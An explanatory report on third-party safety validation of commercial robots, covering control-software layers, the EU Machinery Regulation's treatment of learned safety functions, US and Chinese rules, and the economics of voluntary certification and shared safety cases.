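# Third-party validation of commercial robots: independent assessors, shared safety cases and manufacturers' incentives

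## What is being validated, and who can validate it

Companies sell commercial robots for use in workplaces, shops, public places and homes. Examples include arms that pack boxes, carts that move stock around a warehouse and humanoids that carry crates. Software controls how these robots move near people. Usually the manufacturer alone checks that software and declares the robot safe, which the industry calls self-declaration. Alternatively, a third-party assessor, independent of both manufacturer and buyer, can examine the product or its safety evidence and report a judgement.

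Such bodies already certify robots. At the 2026 IFA electronics fair in Berlin, the German testing company TÜV Rheinland awarded certificates to several Chinese robot makers. One model, the AGIBOT A3 Ultra, received certificates for electrical, mechanical and functional safety, according to China Money Network's *TÜV Rheinland Certifies Multiple Robot Products at IFA 2026* (2026), which repeats TÜV Rheinland's own announcement. Functional safety concerns whether control systems carry out their protective functions reliably.

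Three questions bear on whether this kind of outside validation could become normal for robot control software. Why would manufacturers accept it where the law does not require it? How could competitors share safety cases, the documents arguing that a robot is safe, without revealing trade secrets? And what results can be expected, judging by the long record of machinery certification? The answers depend a good deal on which part of the robot the assessor examines.

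### The layers of control software

A robot's control software has roughly four layers, though manufacturers divide them differently. Task planning sets what the robot does next, such as fetching a crate. Perception turns readings from cameras, lasers and other sensors into an estimate of where objects and people are. Motion control converts a planned movement into commands for the motors. The safety controller is a separate and much simpler device that can slow or stop the machine whatever the other layers command. *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea of a safety controller to work from 1986 that described an additional control device for emergency stops and for limits on speed and force.

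Digit, a two-legged robot from Agility Robotics, keeps its protective equipment separate from the systems that direct its work. Operators map the work cell and schedule jobs on a cloud platform, and the robot scans QR codes to fix its position relative to the racks, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025). Digit moved 66 totes an hour this way at a trade show. Its protective equipment consists of an emergency-stop button, a safety PLC (an industrial computer designed for protective functions) and a communication link designed for safety messages. Even with this equipment, Digit still had to work inside a defined zone in July 2025.

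An assessor needs to know which layers carry safety functions, meaning functions whose failure would raise the risk of injury. Engineers grade the reliability of a safety function by performance level, from a (lowest) to e. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reproduces some of the default grades in ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots. Level d applies to the protective stop, which a sensor triggers when someone comes too close, and to the function that holds a robot to its reduced speed of at most 250 millimetres a second. The emergency stop needs only level c, presumably because it is a backup that a person presses, while the protective stop has to work even when nobody has noticed the danger.

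Task planning normally carries no safety function. A robot that fetches the wrong crate is only a nuisance, as long as the safety controller still stops it in time. Some perception components do carry a safety function. A camera that only finds crates does not, but a scanner that triggers the protective stop does, and robot makers can buy that part already certified. Automation World's *Sonair Launches Safety-Certified Sensor for Robots and Industrial Automation* (2026) describes one such product, an ultrasonic sensor for mobile robots that its maker calls the first of its kind.

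Motion control depends on the robot's body. When the power is cut, brakes hold an arm bolted to the floor in place, but a robot that balances on two legs may fall on whoever is next to it. The balancing software therefore becomes part of the safety problem. Novanta, a supplier that sits on the relevant standards group, identifies this as the new difficulty with humanoids in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*.

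### Why a learned component is harder to check

A fixed rule might require a robot to stop if its scanner reports anything closer than 2.5 metres. An assessor can read the rule, test it with objects at 2.49 and 2.51 metres, and trace every path through the few lines of code that implement it.

A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. A typical example is a neural network that marks the people in a camera image. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, and no line of code defines a person, so the assessor has to test it on examples. A correct output on one image is only limited evidence that the network will be right on the next, where the light has changed or a shelf hides half the body. The dangerous examples are also rare almost by definition.

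Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, reports a complaint from Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit that a polished demonstration shows what a robot does in good conditions, but not how it would behave in a home with children, pets, clutter and partly hidden objects. iMerit would benefit commercially from the conclusion that robots need more data, but Cass's point about demonstrations holds even without that conclusion. Factories pose similar problems. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) mentions that reflections and dust disrupt robot perception.

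Performance level d corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. For switches and circuits, engineers calculate that figure from the known failure rates of the parts. Nobody has comparable rates for a neural network's misjudgements, so assessors have to rely on testing. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting that chance to 5% gives T ≈ 3/λ. An assessor who wants 95% confidence in a rate below one per million hours therefore needs about three million hours without a failure, or some 340 years for a single robot. A fleet of a thousand could do it in about four months, provided that the test conditions matched real use and nobody changed the network during the test.

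The usual solution is to keep the learned component out of the safety functions and let a fixed-rule safety controller overrule it. This works well for hazards that a simple rule can express, such as a limit on distance, speed or force. It does much less to stop a robot from handing a toddler a kitchen knife, because the robot can do that slowly and with very little force. Koetsier argues that if a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, something has already gone wrong earlier in its decision-making.

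### Who checks, and what the check produces

Conformity assessment means showing that a product meets stated requirements, and anyone can do it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2020) classifies assessments by who performs them. The maker's own checks are "first-party", and so are checks by an outside consultant if the maker hires the consultant and controls the work. Checks by someone with a user's interest in the product are "second-party". A warehouse operator that examines a robot before ordering fifty is one example, and ISO also includes consumer groups and consumer-protection regulators because they represent users. A "third-party" assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product.

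Each possible validator has a weakness. The maker knows the software best but has an interest in its passing. The buyer wants the truth but seldom gets to see the source code. An independent body has to learn the product from outside, and someone has to pay it. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, says that self-declaration generally suits products when failing to conform has minor consequences, or when there are adequate penalties or ways to remove bad products from the market. A robot that can crush a hand does not meet the first condition, so the case for self-declaration has to rest on penalties and recalls.

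People often use "testing", "inspection" and "certification" interchangeably. Testing determines a characteristic by a set procedure, such as how many milliseconds an arm takes to stop from full speed. Inspection examines something against requirements and often involves professional judgement, for instance about whether a scanner is mounted where it covers the doorway. Carnahan and Phelps add that an inspection generally holds only for the items inspected, or for the lot that the samples came from. Testing and inspection both produce findings, but neither includes a statement that the product conforms. Certification is such a statement issued by an independent body.

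Accreditation applies to the assessor, not the robot. An accreditation body confirms that a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial for a stated kind of work. Accreditation bodies declare their own compliance with the standard that governs them, although their peers may also evaluate them. ISO does not certify anything, so an "ISO certificate" always comes from another organisation.

A certificate gives assurance that a product met specified requirements, but under ISO's definition that assurance is not in itself a legal guarantee. The certificate covers only the exact product version, functions, uses and standards in its scope. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot that meets a standard for the electrical safety of its cord but can still be dangerous, because the standard leaves out the heating element. Similarly, a robot's electrical certificate does not cover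 whether its cameras can detect a child.

The scope of validation is a problem for robot arms because Part 1 of ISO 10218 treats the robot as an incomplete machine (ISO, 2025). Someone later adds a tool, such as a gripper or blade, and Gleirscher and colleagues note that the tool, load or process often poses a greater threat than the robot. Users also have responsibilities, and a US standard for industrial mobile robots deals specifically with those in daily operation (*New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series*, Automation World, 2026).

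### Safety cases and checklists

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A full safety case connects many smaller arguments. The example below shows one of them, with made-up figures.

The claim is that in a certain packing cell, the arm stands still before anyone who walks in can touch it. The argument starts from a laser scanner that detects a person 2.5 metres from the nearest point the arm can reach. The scanner and safety controller take 0.1 seconds to react and the arm takes another 0.4 seconds to stop. Designers commonly assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second and allow up to 1.2 metres for an outstretched arm, so the distance the cell needs is

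(0.1 + 0.4) × 1.6 + 1.2 = 2.0 metres,

which leaves half a metre to spare. The evidence consists of stopping times that engineers measured with the heaviest permitted load, the scanner's certificate, and a floor plan with the distances marked.

Writing the argument out lets a critic see which parts to challenge. The critic can ask, for example, what happens if dust blocks the scanner or somebody runs. If the owner fits a heavier gripper and the arm now takes 0.8 seconds to stop, the required distance becomes 2.64 metres and the claim is false, although every component still works as certified. The load limit is an assumption of use, a condition that must hold in the final robot or workplace for the evidence to apply.

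Assessors can also work through a checklist of clauses from a standard, checking, for example, that a protective stop is present, level d is reached and reduced speed is within the limit. This is quicker, and two assessors should reach much the same answer. But a checklist covers only the hazards that the standard's committee foresaw. A balancing robot could fully satisfy a clause on emergency stops by cutting all power at the press of a button, and then topple onto the person who pressed it. Gleirscher and colleagues describe this general type of hazard, in which no function fails and the system meets its requirements but still becomes unsafe. A safety case at least requires an explanation of why stopping makes people safer. However, it takes more work to write and more judgement to review, and a bad argument can look impressive.

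The two approaches mix in practice. Earlier editions of ISO 10218 called for level d for every safety function. Under the 2025 edition, IBF Solutions explains, a designer can use the default level for each function or justify a different one with a more thorough risk assessment, which involves extra paperwork.

### The main standards

Two general standards, both in force, underlie the robot standards. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers the functional safety of electronic and programmable systems across industries. Gleirscher and colleagues count ISO 10218 among its many derivatives. ISO 13849 covers the safety-related parts of machine control systems and defines the performance levels.

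ISO 10218 covers industrial robots in Part 1 and their applications and work cells in Part 2. The current edition dates from February 2025. On 7 September 2026 the European Union listed both parts as harmonised standards under its Machinery Directive, so a maker who follows them is legally presumed to meet the safety requirements they cover. Whether the maker must also use an outside assessor is a separate legal question.

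Outside industry, ISO 13482 applies to service robots in personal and commercial use. Its first edition dates from 2014, and the replacement had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026. The testing company Intertek already advertises a webinar on "EN ISO 13482:2026" (*Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*). UL 3300 is the US and Canadian national standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. Assessors including UL Solutions already certify robots to it (*Consumer and Commercial Robots*).

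ISO 25785-1 is meant to cover industrial mobile robots that must balance actively, but it was still a committee draft in June 2026. According to Novanta, work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which suggests completion in mid-2028. Digit, one such robot, had already moved more than 300,000 orders for the logistics company GXO by mid-2025. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, also found that safety standards lag behind the technology. Even when ISO 25785-1 is complete, it will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. Makers of humanoids for shops or homes will have to look to other standards, such as ISO 13482.

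## Finding out whether an outside assessor is required

European law lets most robot makers declare conformity without an outside assessor. The main exception concerns safety functions that rely on machine learning, and lawyers, testers and industry disagree about how far it reaches. The rules are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 on 20 January 2027. A manufacturer can work through it in this order:

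1. Check whether the robot counts as machinery. If it does not, other product laws decide who assesses it.
2. List the robot's safety functions and find any that a learned component carries out.
3. If such a component has "self-evolving behaviour", Part A of Annex I applies. A notified body, meaning an assessor authorised by an EU member state, must then take part.
4. If Part A does not apply, look for the product in Part B. The maker of a Part B product can self-declare only by following harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.
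5. If the product is in neither part, self-declare.

### Whether the robot counts as machinery

The European Union defines machinery as an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, joined for a specific application and fitted with a drive that does not rely directly on human or animal effort. A robot still counts as machinery if it lacks only its application software, or if a company builds it for its own use. A warehouse operator that builds its own robots therefore has a manufacturer's duties.

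An arm sold without a gripper usually has no specific application yet, so the law treats it as partly completed machinery. Its maker prepares technical documents and a "declaration of incorporation", and the conformity assessment procedures do not apply at that stage. The company that adds the gripper and finishes the cell becomes the manufacturer of the machine and has to complete the remaining steps.

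The Regulation excludes some products, including machines designed for military or police use and research machines for temporary use in laboratories. It also excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment directive covers them, which could matter a great deal for humanoid robots in homes.

### The procedures

Part A has six categories, four of which are mechanical, such as vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated tools. Item 5 covers separately sold safety components that use machine learning with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour. Item 6 covers machinery with such systems built in. Both items apply only if the learning system ensures a safety function, which under the Regulation must serve a protective measure.

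For a Part A product, Article 25 offers a choice of three procedures:

- In type-examination, the notified body examines the design, and the maker then ensures that every unit matches the approved type.
- Under full quality assurance, the notified body assesses the maker's quality system.
- In unit verification, it examines the individual machine, which suits one-off installations.

Whichever the maker chooses, the notified body's number follows the CE marking, so a buyer can see that an outside body took part.

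Part B lists nineteen categories, mostly traditional dangerous machinery such as circular saws, chainsaws and presses. Two categories matter for robots: protective devices that detect people, such as laser scanners, and logic units that ensure safety functions, such as safety controllers. Their makers have to use one of the three procedures with a notified body unless they follow harmonised standards or common specifications that cover everything relevant. The European Commission can issue common specifications when harmonised standards are missing.

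Annex I does not list industrial robots as such, so an ordinary robot goes through internal production control, the legal name for self-declaration. This applies even if its maker departs from the harmonised standards. The maker can still hire an assessor, but the legal declaration rests on the maker's own check.

### Why learned safety functions are in Part A

Under Article 6(7), a category belongs in Part A if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one of these conditions: harmonised standards are missing or makers keep misapplying them; similar serious accidents keep happening because of risks that the design leaves in place; or existing risk assessment methods are uncertain for a new technology. A category with a serious inherent risk that meets none of these conditions goes into Part B.

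Learned safety functions clearly meet the condition on uncertain methods. DGUV Forum (2025), the journal of the German accident insurers, argues that classical methods cannot rigorously prove that AI systems are safe. UNM's *Guide pratique sur la notion d’IA* (2025), which French standardisation experts wrote for machine builders, finds the same problem with ISO 13849. Under that standard, engineers should control software development from specification to verification, which they cannot yet do for machine learning. The standard also allows black-box testing, but its test protocols assume full control over environmental conditions.

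There were also still no harmonised standards on AI under the Regulation in August 2026, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe. The Commission can move a category from one part of Annex I to the other as evidence changes. Good standards would remove one reason for keeping learned safety functions in Part A, but the uncertainty about methods would remain until assessors had better methods.

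### Trained, then frozen

Most neural networks in machines are trained before sale and then run with fixed parameters. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether such a network qualifies. The answer determines whether many makers of robots with learned person detectors need a notified body.

Recital 55, in the Regulation's explanatory preamble, limits the outside assessment of safety software to self-evolving systems that use machine learning. It excludes software that cannot learn or evolve and that engineers have programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network meets the first condition for exclusion because it no longer learns, but it fits the second badly because nobody programmed its rules. Gorenflos López (2025), in *Regulierte Intelligenz*, a presentation for the German engineering association VDMA, treats the recital's two descriptions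 of software as extremes with many gradations between them, and tentatively suggests that official guidance might clarify the matter.

Some advisers read the exception narrowly. *MVO und Product Compliance* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, excludes systems that have finished training. *Die neue Maschinen-Verordnung* (2026), a set of slides from the Austrian metal technology industry (Metalltechnische Industrie), does the same, citing recital 55.

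Intertek (2025) reads the Regulation broadly, counting a pre-trained network even if its parameters never change again, because its behaviour came from learning. Intertek sells testing and would gain from this interpretation, and it cites "expert interpretations" without naming any. UNM's guide is better support for the broad reading. It interprets AI in the Regulation as a previously trained model run by a machine's control system, and states that a system does not train and work at the same time. Contributors to the guide included testing bodies and the French labour ministry, but also manufacturers such as Schneider Electric and Michelin, who would have to pay for the assessments.

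The text of the Regulation partly supports both readings. Annex III requires makers to assess hazards foreseeable at the time of sale from the "intended evolution" of self-evolving behaviour. This makes most sense if the behaviour changes after the sale, which favours the narrow reading. But Annex III also forbids a machine from changing its own settings or rules, including while it learns, if the changes could create danger. Few makers are likely to let a safety function keep learning under that restriction, so items 5 and 6 would cover little under the narrow reading.

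The purpose of Part A also supports the broad reading. Freezing a network stops it from drifting, but an assessor still cannot read its rules or calculate its failure rate. But "self-evolving" is an odd description of something that has stopped changing, so a court could reasonably adopt either reading.

Official guidance has not settled the question. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the group writing the Commission's guide first met in January 2025 and assigned AI-based safety functions to one of its subgroups. In October 2026 the writing group had still not fully agreed on the draft about those functions. On 5 November the Machinery Expert Group, which advises the Commission, approved four chapters, on protection against corruption of control systems, seats and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. Even a finished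 guide would not be legally binding.

For now, a maker with a frozen network in a safety function must risk either spending money and time on a notified body unnecessarily or self-declaring wrongly. If it self-declares wrongly, the robot has skipped a compulsory procedure, and the maker may have to withdraw or recall it. The cautious choice is to follow the broad reading or to move the safety function to a conventional device.

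The dispute matters less for a person detector that a supplier sells separately. Even on the narrow reading, such a device appears to belong in Part B, among the protective devices that detect people. Its maker could self-declare only by applying harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, and no such standards for AI existed in August 2026. If a robot maker built the same network into its own robot, neither list would cover it on the narrow reading. That would reward makers for keeping detectors in-house, which is hard to justify on safety grounds.

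### The request for a delay

In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions*, European associations of machine builders asked the Commission in September 2025 to postpone items 5 and 6 until at least 24 months after the guide had settled what the items mean. They argued mainly that functional safety is part of the deeper layers of a machine's architecture, so a company that guesses wrong about the scope may have to redesign the product. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* names the signatories as CECE, CECIMO, EGMF and FEM, which represent makers of construction equipment, machine tools, garden machinery and materials-handling equipment.

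The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed any delay. It argued that Annex I is already clear and that the law treats AI safety functions as high-risk for good reason. It also pointed out that notified bodies can be accredited without harmonised standards, through a review of their procedures, staff competence and demonstrations on test models. The guide had no reliable completion date, so a delay counted from its completion could have lasted indefinitely.

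ETUC was right about the open-ended delay, but its claim that the text is clear fits poorly with the disagreement over frozen models. Industry soon dropped this part of its request. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), published in January, asks only for a delay to the cybersecurity requirements. IBF Solutions found no stated reason for the change and suggests a narrower request may have seemed more likely to succeed. Items 5 and 6 still apply from 20 January 2027.

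### How much of the robot the notified body examines

If a robot falls under item 6, the notified body has to assess only the embedded systems, not the complete machine. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) state this in recommendation CNB/M/00.513, which the Machinery Expert Group endorsed in November 2025. Notified bodies use such recommendations as general guidance, and this one follows the wording of item 6, which applies "in respect only of those systems".

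This keeps the assessment affordable, because a maker can have only the person detector examined and self-declare the rest of the robot, including the arms, wheels and battery. But a detector's safety depends on the robot around it, just as the safety of the scanner in the packing cell depended on how quickly the arm stopped. The recommendation does not specify how far the assessor should look into braking distances and camera positions. Buyers could also mistake the notified body's number beside the CE marking for approval of the whole robot.

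### What changed in July 2026

Until July 2026, a learned safety function in a robot was due to come under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act of 2024. The AI Act has its own rules for high-risk AI systems, covering subjects such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Only a few provisions of the AI Act apply directly to products in Section B, so the high-risk rules do not apply directly to machinery.

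The Commission must bring back similar obligations through the Machinery Regulation by adopting delegated acts, which are detailed rules made under powers granted by Parliament and the member states. These acts will add requirements to the regulation's Annex III that reflect the AI Act's technical rules and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, makers can use the AI Act's harmonised standards to show that they meet the corresponding requirements.

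VDMA had lobbied for the move and warned during the negotiations that a halfway solution might be worse than the original provisions. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, describes the machinery amendment as a late proposal that remained contentious for a long time. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe’s workers* objects that the amendment temporarily leaves machinery makers without equivalent AI rules.

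The gap is smaller than this criticism implies. The same law postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products until 2 August 2028, so machinery will not lag behind those products if the delegated acts arrive on time. Workers will still wait a year longer than under the AI Act's original timetable. EUROGIP argues that the aim was to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, but that the result depends on what the delegated acts contain.

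The amendment left items 5 and 6 unchanged but made their meaning more important. The AI Act generally classes a safety component as high-risk only if the product also requires third-party assessment. If a frozen detector built into a robot falls outside Part A, it may therefore be exempt from both the future AI requirements and assessment by a notified body.

One of the notified bodies' recommendations, CNB/M/00.514, also needs revision. It advises them to check high-risk systems against the AI Act's technical requirements, but its wording comes from an article on products in Section A, which no longer includes machinery.

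### The United States and China

In the United States, the employer is largely responsible for finding out. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) generally requires electrical equipment in workplaces to be approved. This usually means certification by a nationally recognised testing laboratory, a private body that OSHA recognises for particular test standards. If no such laboratory certifies that kind of equipment, a government authority can inspect it. For equipment custom-made for one customer, the manufacturer's own test data can be enough if the employer keeps them available for OSHA.

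This approval requirement brings outside assessors into far more ordinary robot sales than the EU's rules do, but its purpose is electrical safety, and it does not single out learned components. Test standards can cover more than the electrical rules require. An employer who wants to rely on a certificate to UL 3300, the service-robot standard, should check that OSHA's recognition of the laboratory includes that standard.

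A robot without a certification mark can undergo field evaluation. An assessor examines the machine where it is installed and labels it, and the local electrical authority decides whether to accept the label. Because each label covers only one unit, field evaluation suits a custom-built cell better than a large fleet of identical carts.

China has concentrated on writing standards. Xinhua reported in 2026 on a proposal for at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots. That number does not show how many robots will need an outside assessor, because Chinese law distinguishes mandatory national standards from recommended ones, and compulsory certification depends on a separate product catalogue. A maker who wants to sell in China has to check the status of each standard and then the catalogue.

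### Three robots

The first example is an arm that picks parts from a bin inside a fence. A neural network chooses where to grip, while an interlocked gate and a conventional safety controller protect people. UNM's guide covers a similar case, in which the network cannot change the arm's range of movement, speed or acceleration, so the guide treats operator safety as it would for a robot without AI. The network has no safety function, so the company that completes the cell can self-declare in the EU. In an American factory, the employer would still need approval for the electrical equipment.

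The second robot is a warehouse cart with a learned person detector. Suppose a certified laser scanner triggers the protective stop, and the detector only helps the cart choose a smoother route around people. The detector then has no safety function, provided the maker's risk assessment does not rely on it. A maker that counts on the detector to prevent collisions cannot avoid the assessor by calling it a convenience feature.

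If the detector itself triggers the stop, it has a safety function. A detector that keeps learning in the warehouse falls under Part A on either reading. A frozen detector falls under Part A on the broad reading, under item 6 if the cart's maker built it in and item 5 if a supplier sells it separately. The notified body would examine the detector, and the cart's maker would declare the rest. On the narrow reading, the maker could self-declare a cart with a built-in frozen detector.

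The home humanoid is the hardest case, and the first question is whether it is legally machinery. A robot that washes dishes and folds laundry might count as a household appliance, a term the Machinery Regulation does not define. If it counts as one, and the radio equipment directive covers it because it uses Wi-Fi, the Machinery Regulation and its Part A do not apply. The AI Act's high-risk rules could still apply to it directly if their other conditions were met, because the radio equipment directive remains in Section A of the Act's Annex I. A home humanoid could therefore come under different AI rules from a nearly identical robot in a factory.

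If the humanoid counts as machinery, its maker has to decide which learned components serve protective measures. A network that stops the arms when a child comes close clearly does. Balancing is less clear, because a fall can injure someone but the maker could argue that staying upright is part of walking rather than a protective measure. That argument would be much weaker for a learned routine that lowers the robot gently to the floor in an emergency, because its purpose is to protect people. If such a routine is frozen before sale, the maker again faces the unresolved question about items 5 and 6. OSHA's approval rule applies to employers, so it would not help an American family that bought the same robot.

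## Deciding whether to volunteer for outside validation

European law lets most robot makers declare for themselves that their products comply, so they don't have to pay an outside assessor, but some do anyway. The standard economic explanation is that buyers cannot see how safe a robot is, and a credible certificate lets the makers of safer robots charge more. This theory predicts which makers will volunteer and how high the cost must be to deter them, but evidence from real robots supports only parts of it.

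### How hidden quality leads to certificates

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a used-car market in which sellers know which cars are bad and buyers do not. Buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and withdraw, which lowers the average, so buyers offer even less. Robot buyers have a similar problem. A warehouse operator who tries out a robotic cart for a week learns how fast it works but almost nothing about an accident that happens once in ten years, so a maker that spends extra on preventing that accident may never get the money back.

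*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) show how voluntary disclosure can reveal quality to buyers. Suppose sellers can prove their quality for free and cannot fake the proof. The best seller discloses, because a price based on average quality is too low for its product. Buyers then think less of the sellers who stay silent, so the next best discloses too, and this continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by disclosing. *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) adds a cost of disclosure and shows that the process then stops partway.

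As a made-up example, suppose the expected accident loss over a robot's working life is spread evenly across makers from 0 to 40 thousand euros. Each maker knows its own figure. Certification reveals that figure exactly and costs c thousand euros per robot. Buyers deduct a certified robot's expected loss from the price they will pay. For an uncertified robot, they deduct the average expected loss of all uncertified robots.

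Before anyone certifies, buyers deduct 20 from the price of every robot. If c = 5, a maker whose robots have a loss of 12 would give up only 12 + 5 = 17 by certifying, so it gains by doing so, as does every maker with a loss below 15. Once those makers have certified, the remaining losses run from 15 to 40 and average 27.5, so makers with losses below 22.5 also gain by certifying. The next round moves the cutoff to 26.25, and further rounds bring it closer to 30. At a cutoff of 30, the uncertified robots have an average loss of 35, which is exactly what a maker with a loss of 30 would give up by certifying.

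In general, if every maker below a cutoff t certifies, the others average (t + 40)/2. The maker at the cutoff is indifferent, so

t + c = (t + 40)/2, which gives t = 40 − 2c.

| Cost per robot (thousand euros) | Makers who certify have losses below | Share of makers who certify | Share of all accident losses from uncertified robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 30 | 75% | 44% |
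| 10 | 20 | 50% | 75% |
| 15 | 10 | 25% | 94% |
| 20 | 0 | none | 100% |

The main weakness of a voluntary system is that the robots that most need an outside check are the least likely to get one. Even at c = 5, the quarter of makers who stay out account for 44% of expected losses (last column, which assumes that all makers sell equally many robots). But certification does reward improvement. If a certified maker cuts its expected loss by a thousand euros, its price rises by a thousand, while an uncertified maker gets no increase for the same improvement.

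The cost of an assessment per robot depends heavily on how many robots it is spread across. A €300,000 assessment adds €5,000 to the cost of each of 60 robots, but €15,000 to each of 20. Small makers are therefore the first to decide against validation, including some whose robots are very safe.

Sharing evidence would help them most. Suppose €240,000 of that bill covers work that four small makers all need, such as test methods and the analysis of a safety controller they all buy from the same supplier. If they split this part equally, each pays €60,000 for it plus €60,000 for work specific to its own robot. On a fleet of 20, c falls from 15 to 6, and the share of makers who certify rises from 25% to 70%.

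### When buyers cannot read the certificate

The example assumes that buyers know what a certificate is worth. Suppose a second certifier also charges 5 but reports a very low loss for any robot, and buyers cannot tell its certificates from the strict certifier's. Every maker would buy one, including a maker with a true loss of 38. Buyers would eventually notice that certified robots are no safer than robots in general. A certificate would then add nothing to the price, and a maker with a loss of 2 would have no way to prove it. Akerlof's problem would return, unless buyers could learn from accreditation or experience which assessors to trust.

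Real certificates are also much less detailed than the one in the example, and normally state only that a product met a standard, not its expected loss. If the pass mark were an expected loss of 20 and c were 5, every maker with a loss below 20 would certify, because certified robots would average 10 and the others 30. But a maker with a loss of 19 would get the same price as one with a loss of 1, so neither would gain by improving further.

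Buyers must also bear the losses themselves, or they have little reason to pay for safety. They may not bear the full loss, because robots can injure workers and passers-by, and public insurance may cover part of the cost. If buyers bear only half of the loss, the cutoff falls to 40 − 4c, so half of makers certify at c = 5 and none at c = 10. The strength of the incentive therefore depends on who pays after an accident and on whether customers, insurers or courts treat a certified robot differently.

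### What customers ask for, and what makers have had certified

Large warehouse customers provide the best evidence of demand. Robots at fulfilment centres such as those of Amazon and GXO must undergo field audits by a nationally recognised testing laboratory, according to Agility Robotics' *Digit passes OSHA-recognized safety field inspection at ecommerce customer fulfillment site*. Under such a requirement, the maker weighs the cost of certification against its whole profit on the sale, not just against a better price. A maker with a profit of 30 thousand euros per robot would pay for certification even at c = 20, where nobody in the example volunteers.

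Outside validation is not entirely voluntary when customers require it. American employers generally need approval for electrical equipment already, so these customers are partly passing their own legal duty on to the supplier.

Digit, Agility Robotics' two-legged robot, passed a field evaluation by a laboratory at an e-commerce customer's site. Agility says these evaluations examine mechanical, shock and interaction hazards, among other things. The company admits that field evaluations are site-specific, but it also says that passing one "proves" Digit is ready for real-world applications. That claim is too strong, because the laboratory approved Digit in one workplace, with the safeguards installed there. Agility lists ISO 10218 and ISO 13849 among the standards its safety work draws on, but it does not say that the laboratory certified Digit to them. The approval seems to have helped Agility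 commercially, since the company credits it with allowing Digit to take on a new job, recycling totes.

Simbe's Tally, a robot that drives along supermarket aisles and scans the shelves, is certified to UL 3300, the service-robot standard. The certification covers the product rather than each installation, so it can apply to the same version of Tally in many shops. Retailers have reason to want outside evidence of its safety because shoppers and their children walk around Tally all day.

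The Chinese company AGIBOT has had the most models certified. China Money Network reports that TÜV Rheinland had tested and certified five other AGIBOT models before the A3 Ultra received its certificates in Berlin. The A3 Ultra also received a certification for the EU's Radio Equipment Directive. The published summary does not name the standards, safety functions or performance levels behind the functional safety certificate. A buyer should ask for them, because such a certificate could cover the emergency stop but not the balancing software.

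AGIBOT probably sought its certificates to gain market access. TÜV Rheinland, which sells certification, has an interest in presenting it as a basis for international expansion, but the argument makes sense for a maker that European buyers hardly know. They can't judge it by its accident record, as they could an established maker, so they have to assume it is no safer than average.

A private certificate does not replace a compulsory assessment by a notified body, even if the same organisation offers both.

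### Insurance

An insurer has the same problem as the buyers in the example, but with more money at stake. It has few claims from humanoids, so it may charge every owner for the average risk or refuse cover. A strict certificate could let it charge less to cover safer robots. If the owner saved €1,500 a year for five years, the total saving of €7,500 would more than cover a certification cost of €5,000 per robot. Insurers have used inspection this way before, most famously for steam boilers.

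There is little evidence that outside validation lowers insurance premiums for robots. Agility Robotics calls Digit "insurable" because of its field approvals, but gives no premium or policy terms. A maker should therefore not count on a discount until it has one in writing. It can ask insurers for quotes with and without a specific certificate, then compare the difference with the assessor's fee.

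### What a certificate does in court

The EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, even if they took all reasonable care. Software counts as a product, whether engineers wrote its rules or it learned them. Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and they cannot claim for property they use exclusively for work. For example, a warehouse worker injured by a robot can use it to claim against the manufacturer, but the warehouse company cannot use it to recover the value of smashed stock.

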